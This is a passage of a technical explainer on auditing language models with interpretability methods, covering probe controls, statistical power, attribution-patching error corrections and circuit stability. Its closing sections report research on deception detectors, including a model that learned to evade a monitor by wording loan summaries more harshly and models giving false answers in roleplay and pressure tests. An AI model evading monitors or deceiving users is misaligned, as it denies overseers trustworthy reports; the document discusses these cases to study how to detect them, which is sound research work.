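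Recent controls are more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will succeed in a patching test. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position cannot explain.

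The null baseline can also be faulty. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the random-direction baseline to the moral subspace in Qwen, its 95th percentile was 0.92, so almost nothing could have beaten it. A single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen's activations, and random directions drawn to match those activations nearly all pointed along it. Rescaling every dimension to the same scale raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. Rescaling did not change the result for OLMo-3, which has no such dominant dimension. But for the refusal direction, the choice of repair reversed the result. After rescaling, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, but when Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the dominant dimensions, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at another position or with another prompt format, since neither repair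 can be trusted.

Several incompatible explanations may beat a sound null, so beating one is still "a low bar", as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts it. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that uses only the first and one that uses only the second will both reproduce every output. Only intervening on the components can distinguish the two explanations.

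### An outcome with room to move

A sound tool can give erratic results if the outcome it is meant to change is already at its limit. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between paired requests that differed in harmful content. In OLMo-3, the swap shifted the refusal score consistently, by −0.083. In Llama, the shift changed sign from pair to pair, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which made the swap look broken.

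The tool was working, because the same patch moved Llama's moral judgement in a consistent direction. But Llama already refused the harmful requests 83% to 100% of the time, so the refusal score was stuck near its ceiling. Measuring a second outcome that the same intervention should change is a good way to tell this problem, called saturation, from a faulty tool. The best way to prevent saturation is to use requests that the model refuses about half the time.

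Saturation can also make results look more certain than they are. Reblitz-Richardson inserted passages into GPT-OSS's reasoning to push it towards refusing or complying. Incriminating passages made it refuse harmless requests, but exculpating passages did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. The asymmetry score was 1.0. Its bootstrap interval had zero width because a bootstrap resamples the observed data, and resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. The upper limit on the true rate of compliance is about 43% by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials), or 35% by an exact one-sided calculation. GPT-OSS had already been refusing all seven requests without the passages, and almost none of the available requests were near the point where it refused half the time. So Reblitz-Richardson varied the strength of the passages instead. Strong ones reversed 6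 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a replication.

An intervention can also come too late in the model's computation to change the outcome. Reblitz-Richardson used a similar asymmetry score to compare how strongly Llama and OLMo-3 respond to added and removed harmful content. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo-3 −0.20, a difference of 1.03 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.61. But by that layer, the refusal decision was already settled in Llama and not yet in OLMo-3. Removing harmful content affected Llama's refusals at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16.

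At layer 12, before either model had decided, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference shrank to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for that figure, so it is unclear whether any difference remains. The choice of layer also calls for some caution, because picking one where Llama responds to removed content tends to lower Llama's asymmetry. An auditor should set the rule for choosing the layer before comparing the models.

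### A repeat with a retrained probe

Training a probe involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the sample of examples and the wording of the prompts. If two equally accurate probes disagree about a model, at least part of the result comes from those choices. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) calls agreement between such alternatives measurement stability. In an example outside AI auditing, two formulas with similar overall accuracy estimated air temperature from different sets of chemical sensors. The gap between their readings varied with the true temperature, so they could not both be treated as thermometers.

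Changing only the random seed changes the accuracy of some probes. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models handle syntax, reports accuracies for three seeds. A probe on one Llama model scored 0.625 every time, while one on a Gemma model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. The performance of deception probes can depend mostly on the instructions used to elicit the examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which covers 2,000 deception probes trained under different settings, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the dataset. An auditor who retrains with new seeds but the same instructions would miss this largest source of variation.

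Retraining a probe for each condition is a good way to test stability but a poor way to compare the conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of a system prompt and trained a new probe for each. The AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. Most of this apparent change in the model came from changes in the probe, since a single probe, trained on a separate reference prompt and then frozen, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt, both the new and the frozen probe were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

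Auditors should compare probes by their scores on the same cases, because comparing their weights can be misleading. Ten toxicity probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), trained on different subsets of the same data, had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes with such different weights can still give similar scores, because activations hardly vary along most dimensions, and differences between probes along those dimensions barely affect their scores. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well truth probes carried over to new domains, and a version weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98%.

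Agreement between probes does not make them right, either. Jayabahu's AUROC of 0.006 is an average over three separately trained models, with a standard deviation of only 0.005, so the ranking was consistently backwards.

### The smallest effect the design could detect

Suppose an audit finds no effect. Was there none, or was the study too small to find it? The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would probably pick up. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection, it is roughly

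(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. For example, they had Claude Sonnet 4 assess pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

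In this design, only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of an effect. If a share d of n pairs differ, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about √(d/n). With d at 20% and 200 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.20/200), or 8.9 percentage points, so an audit of that size would probably miss an effect like the one for religion. With 1,600 pairs, the minimum falls to 3.1 points.

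But Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so they had to correct for the number of tests, a correction missing from the salmon analysis. At a threshold of 0.1% instead of 5%, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.29, and the smallest effect that 1,600 pairs can detect is 4.6 points. That minimum also depends on the share of differing pairs, which ranged from 5% to 20% in their data. It is half as large at 5% as at 20%.

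More data cannot fix every design. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to estimate one ratio from the saturated Llama experiment, but its interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. An afternoon's power calculation on saved data avoided a pointless run by showing that no feasible number of extra pairs would settle the ratio's value, because the denominator was an effect on a refusal score that could hardly change.

Auditors should not use the minimum detectable effect to compare two results, because two effects on either side of that threshold can be almost equal. With 11 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson found that one patch cleared the threshold and another did not, and took this as a difference in kind. A direct comparison with 23 pairs showed only a difference of degree.

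A study that passes the other checks still needs this calculation. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, reports a clean negative result with successful positive controls. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

### The error that remains

A tool can pass its checks and still be wrong about many real cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a common way of labelling sparse autoencoder features, which names each feature after the next word that is most over-represented when the feature is active. The method rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. The researchers then removed each of 405 strongly labelled features from the model's activations to see whether this harmed predictions of its word more than other predictions.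 It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore carry information, but the removal test left more than half of them unconfirmed.

Some of that shortfall could come from the removal test. Its positive controls worked in only two of the four set-ups. In those two, the test detected 90% of the directions that the researchers had built to affect a particular word, and confirmed 40% of the labelled features. If it detected real features at the same rate, the true share of labelled features with the expected effect would be 0.40/0.90, or 44%, so missed effects would explain little of the shortfall. But real features may be harder to detect than purpose-built directions. Switching features on where they are normally inactive, instead of removing them, supported 65% of the labels.

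The checks have an unknown miss rate. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the six failures are only the ones somebody caught. An earlier paper by the same author had reported that late layers of a model were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. After publication, a fresh review, rather than the checklist, revealed that most of this gap came from differences in the scale of the activations, and the ratio fell to about 2.

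Above all, these checks do not measure a detector's error rate on the cases under audit. Suppose two detectors both flag every planted example of concealment, beat every null and give stable results when retrained. They are then run on 1,000 real transcripts, 100 of which contain concealment. The first has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 99 transcripts, about 9% of them falsely. The second has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94%, so it flags 104, about 52% of them falsely. An auditor needs trusted labels on real transcripts to find out which detector is more accurate.

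## Measuring and correcting errors in attribution scores

Attribution patching scores are easier to check than a judge's verdicts. An auditor can run activation patching, a slower computation that gives the correct score, on the same component and prompt. The difference between the two scores is the error. To check a judge's verdict, the auditor needs an outside source, usually a person, to supply the right answer.

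That error can be large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Patching every component would avoid the error but require the computation that attribution patching is meant to save, so researchers have tried to predict the error from the model's derivatives or learn it from a small number of exact measurements.

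### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write a for a component's activation, δ for the change the patch makes to it, and M for the output. They count the effect as M after the patch minus M before it, which reverses the sign used in the Paris example. Taylor's theorem splits this effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

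Attribution patching reports only gradient · δ. H is the Hessian, a table of the rates at which the gradient itself changes as the activation moves, and δᵀHδ is the curvature of M along the direction of the patch. The error is therefore

true effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Suppose M(a) = a³, the activation starts at 1, and the patch adds 0.5. The true effect is 1.5³ − 1³, or 2.375. The gradient at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, which is 0.875 too low. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the curvature term is ½ × 6 × 0.5², or 0.75. Adding it gives a second-order estimate of 2.25, which is still 0.125 too low.

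The remainder is at most L × |δ|³ / 6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. In the toy case, L is 6 and the limit on the remainder is exactly 0.125. L is unknown for language models, but Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points on each path. The resulting limit held for 82% of cases on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma-2-2B, so it is only a rough guide.

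This error remains even when the gradient is correct, unlike the missing scale factor that tripled the attribution sum for OLMo-3. It comes mostly from outside the patched component, because the layers after the patch respond to it nonlinearly. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Some earlier corrections relied on local information of this kind, but corrections based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. A useful correction therefore has to account for the later layers.

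### A warning score for each estimate

The reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate it would correct:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |gradient estimate|).

In the toy case, R is 0.75/1.5, or 0.5, and the actual error is 0.58 of the estimate. The largest omitted term hardly matters when R is near 0, but it could double the estimate or cancel it when R is near 1. R's name is confusing because a high score means an unreliable estimate, and R is unrelated to the reliability ratio. The formula does not contain the true effect, so an auditor can calculate R before patching anything. If the gradient estimate is zero, R is undefined and the auditor has to look at the size of the curvature term itself.

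For an activation with 1,000 entries, H has a million entries. The program avoids building H by computing only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. It computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ, and differentiates the result, which takes one extra backward pass. In Zhang and Wang's timings, the whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

R is a fallible detector of bad scores. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 scores from the small model Pythia-410M, counting a score as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the scores and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad. Those figures imply that about 16% of all the scores were bad and that the specificity was about 70%. R is accurate enough to help decide where to focus effort, but not to justify discarding a score. The cut-off may also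 need adjusting for each set-up. In another test on the same model, 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by 10%.

### Correcting with curvature

The obvious correction is to add the curvature term to the gradient estimate, as in the step from 1.5 to 2.25. For example, GPT-2 was given 50 prompts in which one named person gives something to another, and had to complete each with the recipient's name. Attention head L4H11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave it a score of 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so an auditor who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its R was 1.32, well above the cut-off. Adding the curvature term raised its rank to 12th and its score to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect.

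The correction can also increase the error. Suppose M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ, which levels off as a grows, and the patch moves a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 0.95 and the gradient estimate is 3. The curvature term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the gradient estimate. The multi-step correction avoids this by dividing the patch into K equal steps, recalculating the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and adding up the results. In this example, five steps give an estimate of 0.88. The upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K². In the cubic example, two steps give 2.344 and cut the remaining error from 0.125 to 0.031.

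Zhang and Wang tested both corrections on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Facts" is the task of completing sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
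| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The names task shows both the benefit and, on Pythia-410M, the overshoot. The results for facts are harder to explain. The researchers also ran integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points along the path and gives the exact effect with enough points. On Gemma-2-2B it stopped at 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction, and the two methods were also within about half a point of each other on facts for two other models. Both methods should approach the exact effect, but they give similar results that differ from it, so curvature along the path is unlikely to explain most of the remaining error. A mismatch between the patch the researchers ran and the one the formulas describe would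 produce this pattern.

The choice of average matters here too. On factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the median error over all heads fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. The two measures use different denominators, but the contrast is still a reason for caution, because audits usually focus on the heads with the largest effects.

Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure they call "screen, flag, fix". The auditor scores every component with attribution patching, calculates R, and corrects only the components above a cut-off. On GPT-2's names task, using a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation.

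Whether that saves anything over exact patching depends on how the auditor calculates the corrections. Patching one component takes one forward pass. Correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so it costs more than measuring the right answer. The correction can only pay if one Hessian-vector product serves many components at once. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut, which shifts all the components together and then reads off each one's share. But the share of component i is

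½ δᵢ × (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + Hᵢ₃δ₃ + …),

whereas patching component i alone involves only ½ δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ. The extra terms are interactions with all the other components, and they can be large when one component compensates for another. The shortcut is fast partly because it answers a different question.

### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use activation patching to learn the error in attribution patching, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the fact that different components often have similar errors.

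On a single prompt, it works in four steps:

1. Attribution patching scores every neuron in a layer, for example all 14,336 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B.
2. The auditor sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores and patches eight neurons from each group exactly. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. The auditor finds the median error in the pilot and adds it to the score of every unmeasured neuron.
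4. A further 192 exact measurements replace the largest remaining scores.

Using the median error matters because a few huge errors can pull the mean far above the typical error. If five pilot neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. Adding 0.03 improves scores with typical errors, while adding 0.20 would overcorrect them and make them less accurate.

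The pilot also uses 64 measurements that the auditor could have made on the neurons with the largest scores. GUIDED-AP is more accurate than checking only those neurons when the benefit of the best possible shift exceeds the loss from estimating it plus the error that the skipped checks would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift achieved 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit. The average error was 17% lower for names, 20% lower for subject-verb agreement and 26% lower for facts than with checking the largest scores for the same amount of time. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

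The error was already small before these reductions. The next table compares methods on the names task for Gemma-2-9B and gives each method's error as a share of the total size of the true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact checks of the largest scores | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
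| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching every neuron exactly. In separate timings, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches. Patching is therefore the faster way to correct scores one component at a time. An auditor who only wants the ten most important neurons needs neither kind of correction, because checking the largest scores found nearly all of them.

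GUIDED-AP is also not always the fastest way to reach a given accuracy. On names, it was 7.9 times as fast as plain checking at bringing the average error below 1%. On subject-verb agreement, plain checking needed only 32 measurements and was about three times as fast as GUIDED-AP. On facts, GUIDED-AP did not bring the error below 1%.

Each attention head tends to have a similar error from one prompt to the next, and the method can use this to correct scores averaged over many prompts. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on a set of calibration prompts. They averaged each measured head's errors and added that average to the head's mean attribution score on 100 new prompts, which required no further patching. For facts, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% and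 18% of the heads. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse. The gradient scores already contain most of the information about each head, so the limited exact measurements are more useful for estimating the errors in those scores than for estimating the effects directly.

### When a correction misleads

The same method raised the error by 52% on the names task for Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting a correction from an average score reduces its error only if the correction has the same sign as the error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.2, a correction of 0.3 leaves an error of size 0.1, while corrections of 0.5 and −0.1 both leave an error of size 0.3.

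The likely cause is how the researchers chose what to measure. On each calibration prompt, they measured the heads with the largest gradient scores, so a head's measured errors came from prompts on which its score was unusually high. Its average error over all prompts could be quite different. Similarly, on single prompts, estimating the shift from the neurons with the largest scores instead of from a representative pilot raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for names on Gemma-2-9B. Measurements made to check the most important components are a poor guide to the rest, just as a validation sample of the most suspicious transcripts would be for ordinary ones.

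Zhang and colleagues estimate that, where the correction of average effects helped, it would save as much time as its exact measurements take after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. In an audit with fewer prompts, the auditor should spend that time on more exact patching.

### Variation that is not error

An attribution score for one connection between components might be 0.2 on one prompt and 1.4 on the next because the gradient is unreliable, or because the connection matters more on the second prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated these possibilities by measuring the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 on each prompt. They reported the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

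The variation in the exact scores was often close to 0.5. This variation is real, because exact patching has no approximation error. The variation in attribution patching scores was often above 1, which Méloux and colleagues attribute to noise from the approximation.

Part of the increase in the coefficient of variation could come from bias towards zero rather than noise. Their charts show that the approximate scores generally had a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact ones. For example, if the exact scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the approximate scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.2 even though the approximate scores are less spread out. An auditor can separate bias from noise by subtracting the exact score from the approximate one on each prompt. The mean of the differences is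 the bias, and their standard deviation is the noise.

The distinction matters because averaging removes only the noise. For n independent prompts, the standard error of the average, as a share of the mean, is

coefficient of variation / √n.

If the coefficient of variation is 1, the relative standard error of the average is 10% with 100 prompts and 2% with 2,500. Scores that are nearly useless on single prompts can therefore give a precise average. However, averaging does not remove bias. The score of 0.174 for L4H11 was an average over 50 prompts, and it was 4.4 times too small.

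Even an accurate average may be the wrong basis for acting on a particular prompt. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) uses the term "dispersion blindness" for the mistake of choosing a model edit by its average effect when that effect varies widely between prompts. An edit that lowers a harmful tendency by 1 point on average might lower it by 3 on half the prompts and raise it by 1 on the other half.

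### Why circuits are less stable than averages

Researchers often use attribution scores to select a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they take to be responsible for a behaviour. A common method is to keep the connections whose average score exceeds a cut-off, so a small difference in average score can determine whether a connection is included.

Suppose a circuit includes every connection whose average attribution score over 100 prompts exceeds 1.0, and each average has a standard error of 10%. Ten connections have a true average of 1.5 and almost always enter the circuit. Another twenty have a true average of exactly 1.0, so each enters about half the time, and a typical circuit has 20 connections. Two circuits found from separate sets of prompts would share about 15 connections, out of about 25 that appear in at least one of them. Their overlap is therefore only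 15/25, or 0.6, even though every average is accurate to about 10%. More prompts would not help with the borderline connections, because each would still enter about half the time.

This measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. Méloux and colleagues calculated it for circuits found with integrated-gradients versions of attribution patching. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.561. The average hides a wide range:

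| Task | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Choosing a later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Newly generated prompts gave a higher overlap (0.790) than bootstrap samples, as did paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so the datasets may have differed in some other way. The circuits' accuracy also suggests this. On the names task for Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated prompts.

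Changing the method had even larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers compared the circuits from seven settings with the most central of those circuits. On the later-year task, one setting used the median score instead of the sum and a different replacement value for the patch. Its circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the central one. On the names task, the circuit from another setting had an overlap of 0.071.

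These figures come from very small circuits. The sizes Méloux and colleagues report imply that the first pair shared 3 connections out of 35 and the second shared 1 out of 14. In the first pair, one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. On the names task, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison was between circuits that mostly failed to do the task. Changing the replacement value also changes the intervention, so some of the disagreement between circuits comes from measuring a different quantity, not from error. The figures still show that the circuit an auditor finds depends on the settings used, so the auditor needs to report those settings too.

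Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement passes. The threshold is a convention, and a circuit that passes may still be inaccurate. If attribution patching underestimated L4H11's effect on every prompt, the circuit from every bootstrap sample would omit that head, and the result would be stable but incomplete.

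A sensible alternative to reporting a single circuit is to report which connections clearly belong, which clearly don't, and which are uncertain. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on GPT-2's later-year task and obtained 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Just 7 connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and an auditor could defend those 7 much more easily than any single circuit.

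Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Their program deletes a random part of the dataset, searches for a circuit, and repeats this many times. It includes a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes one that is absent from more than a share τ, and abstains on the rest. If each run deletes any given example with probability p, the decisions it does make hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for every dataset that differs by up to

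log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With τ at 95% and p at 90%, the guarantee covers 5 changes. In tests on GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. Five changes is still a mild disturbance, since a bootstrap sample typically leaves out about 37% of the original examples. The guarantee also does nothing about bias in the scores, which deleting examples can't reveal.

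### Predicting interventions that the scores have not seen

Stability tests compare a method with itself. A stricter test is to ask whether the scores predict the results of new interventions. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats every intervention as a measurement in the equation

y = Ax + w.

In the equation y = Ax + w, each row of A lists how far one intervention moves each component, x contains the components' effects, y contains the observed changes in the output, and w is the observed change minus the predicted change. If two heads have effects of 0.4 and 0.3, the predicted change from patching both is 0.7. If the observed change is 0.6, then w is −0.1. w combines the effects of curvature, interactions and sampling error, and it depends on which interventions the auditor chooses.

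The auditor fits or corrects the scores using some interventions, then tests them on held-out interventions that make changes as large as those the audit is about. Erramilli tried this on a small transformer, using 128 interventions that each changed several components. Of these, 72 were for fitting, 24 for choosing between versions of a competing method and 32 for the final test. For large changes, the gradient scores explained 81.8% of the variance in the held-out results. The scores were too high because the output levelled off. Multiplying them all by a single fitted number raised the figure to 96.0%, close to the 96.9% from a method that re-estimated the effects from scratch. Eight interventions were enough to reach 94.8%.

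This correction multiplies every score by the same factor, while GUIDED-AP adds the same amount to each. Neither is right in general, but an auditor can use the held-out interventions to find out which one, if either, suits the model and task.

Some errors cannot be corrected by either method. In the earlier case of two heads that can each supply the right name, suppose that patching both lowers the output by 1. The separate effects are still 0, so their sum and any multiple of it are also 0. The equation needs an extra term for the pair, which the auditor can only estimate from interventions that change both heads together. Erramilli recommends adding such terms only when the simpler scores fail the held-out test and the new terms reliably improve the predictions. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, rescaled separate effects already explained 98.3% of the variance, and pair terms brought no detectable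 improvement. By contrast, *Structure is not mechanism* (2026), a study of text and genomic models that used separate interventions for fitting, calibration and testing, found that a version with pair terms predicted better in all 100 random splits of the data.

The size of an intervention also affects the error. Erramilli divides each observed change by the size ε of the intervention so that results at different sizes are comparable. Curvature makes large interventions less accurate, but the division magnifies any noise that remains in small ones. The limit on the error has the form

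cε + t/ε,

plus sampling error that doesn't depend on ε, where c reflects curvature and t reflects the leftover noise. If c is 0.02 and t is 0.08, the sum is 0.17 at a size of 0.5, falls to 0.08 at a size of 2, and returns to 0.17 at a size of 8. An auditor who makes the smallest possible change in order to stay close to the gradient may end up measuring mostly noise.

### A reference for one intervention

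All these corrections are meant to bring attribution scores closer to the results of activation patching, which gives the exact effect of only the specific intervention used. Patching either of the two heads that can each supply the name, alone, gives a score of 0. A perfectly corrected attribution score would also be 0 for each head, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that either head plays no part in the answer.

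The correct attribution scores depend on the intervention. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the second prompt by adding random noise to the first, and the resulting circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Erramilli points out that an auditor cannot work out from a model's responses which units to patch, and that a mechanism confined to a few units in one description may look spread out in another. Averaging over varied prompts can also mix several mechanisms into a result that doesn't describe any of them.

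Suppose a model denies a loan and explains its decision in writing. Using exact patching, an auditor might find that replacing one attention head's activation reduces the lead of "deny" over "approve" by 0.8 on average, with a narrow interval. The auditor would then have a sound estimate of the head's effect, but would not know whether the explanation was faithful, because the head could have influenced the decision through the written reasoning, by another route, or both.

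## Collecting trusted labels for probes and judges

Someone has to decide the trusted label for each case in the validation sample, because the right answer for a deception probe or a judge of written reasoning can't be computed. A careful reader can usually tell whether a final message mentions a leaked solution. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believed and wanted, and the transcript may not be enough to determine either.

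### What a label of deception has to establish

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes a model that is mistaken, as well as one that knowingly writes something false without meaning to mislead anyone. A confident label therefore requires evidence about what the model believed and why it acted as it did.

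It can be hard to tell deliberate deception from learned behaviour. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. An observer has to change the circumstances to tell the two apart. For example, if the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it probably wasn't trying to change the owner's beliefs.

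The same doubt arises with language models. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor missed. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of harsher wording. If a deception detector doesn't flag these summaries, nobody can tell whether it has made an error.

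Language models rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers often put them in fictional situations. In an example from MASK, a test of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure, but it described its posture and voice as if writing a novel, so it may have been playing a role rather than trying to deceive. All but one of the Google models that Smith and colleagues asked rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than real users' prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

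Lies that a prompt invites are also hard to label. In an early version of another test, the user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says that the correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. A wrong letter counts as deception if the model can answer correctly without the pressure. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It looks more like the model was trying to refuse within the one-letter format than to trick anyone, although it may have meant to deceive the user and been too weak to hide it.

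A prompt can change what a model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

The problem remains with specially trained models, which researchers call model organisms. Training a model to lie may teach it to lie by reflex rather than strategically. Training on synthetic documents about a fictional world can implant a false belief, but this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. The researcher therefore still has to find out what the model believes, and asking it won't reveal the belief if the training also taught the model to hide it.

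### Workarounds and replies

Smith and colleagues consider two other ways to get labels. A chain of thought that spells out a plan to deceive is good evidence for labeling a transcript deceptive. But if researchers label every other transcript honest, any deception the model didn't write down gets labeled honest too. A probe that only detects talk of deception would then appear to work very well. Realistic agent tasks offer another kind of evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. But these tasks also leave more room for innocent explanations.

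Another hope is that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check without examples confidently labeled as strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of its output.

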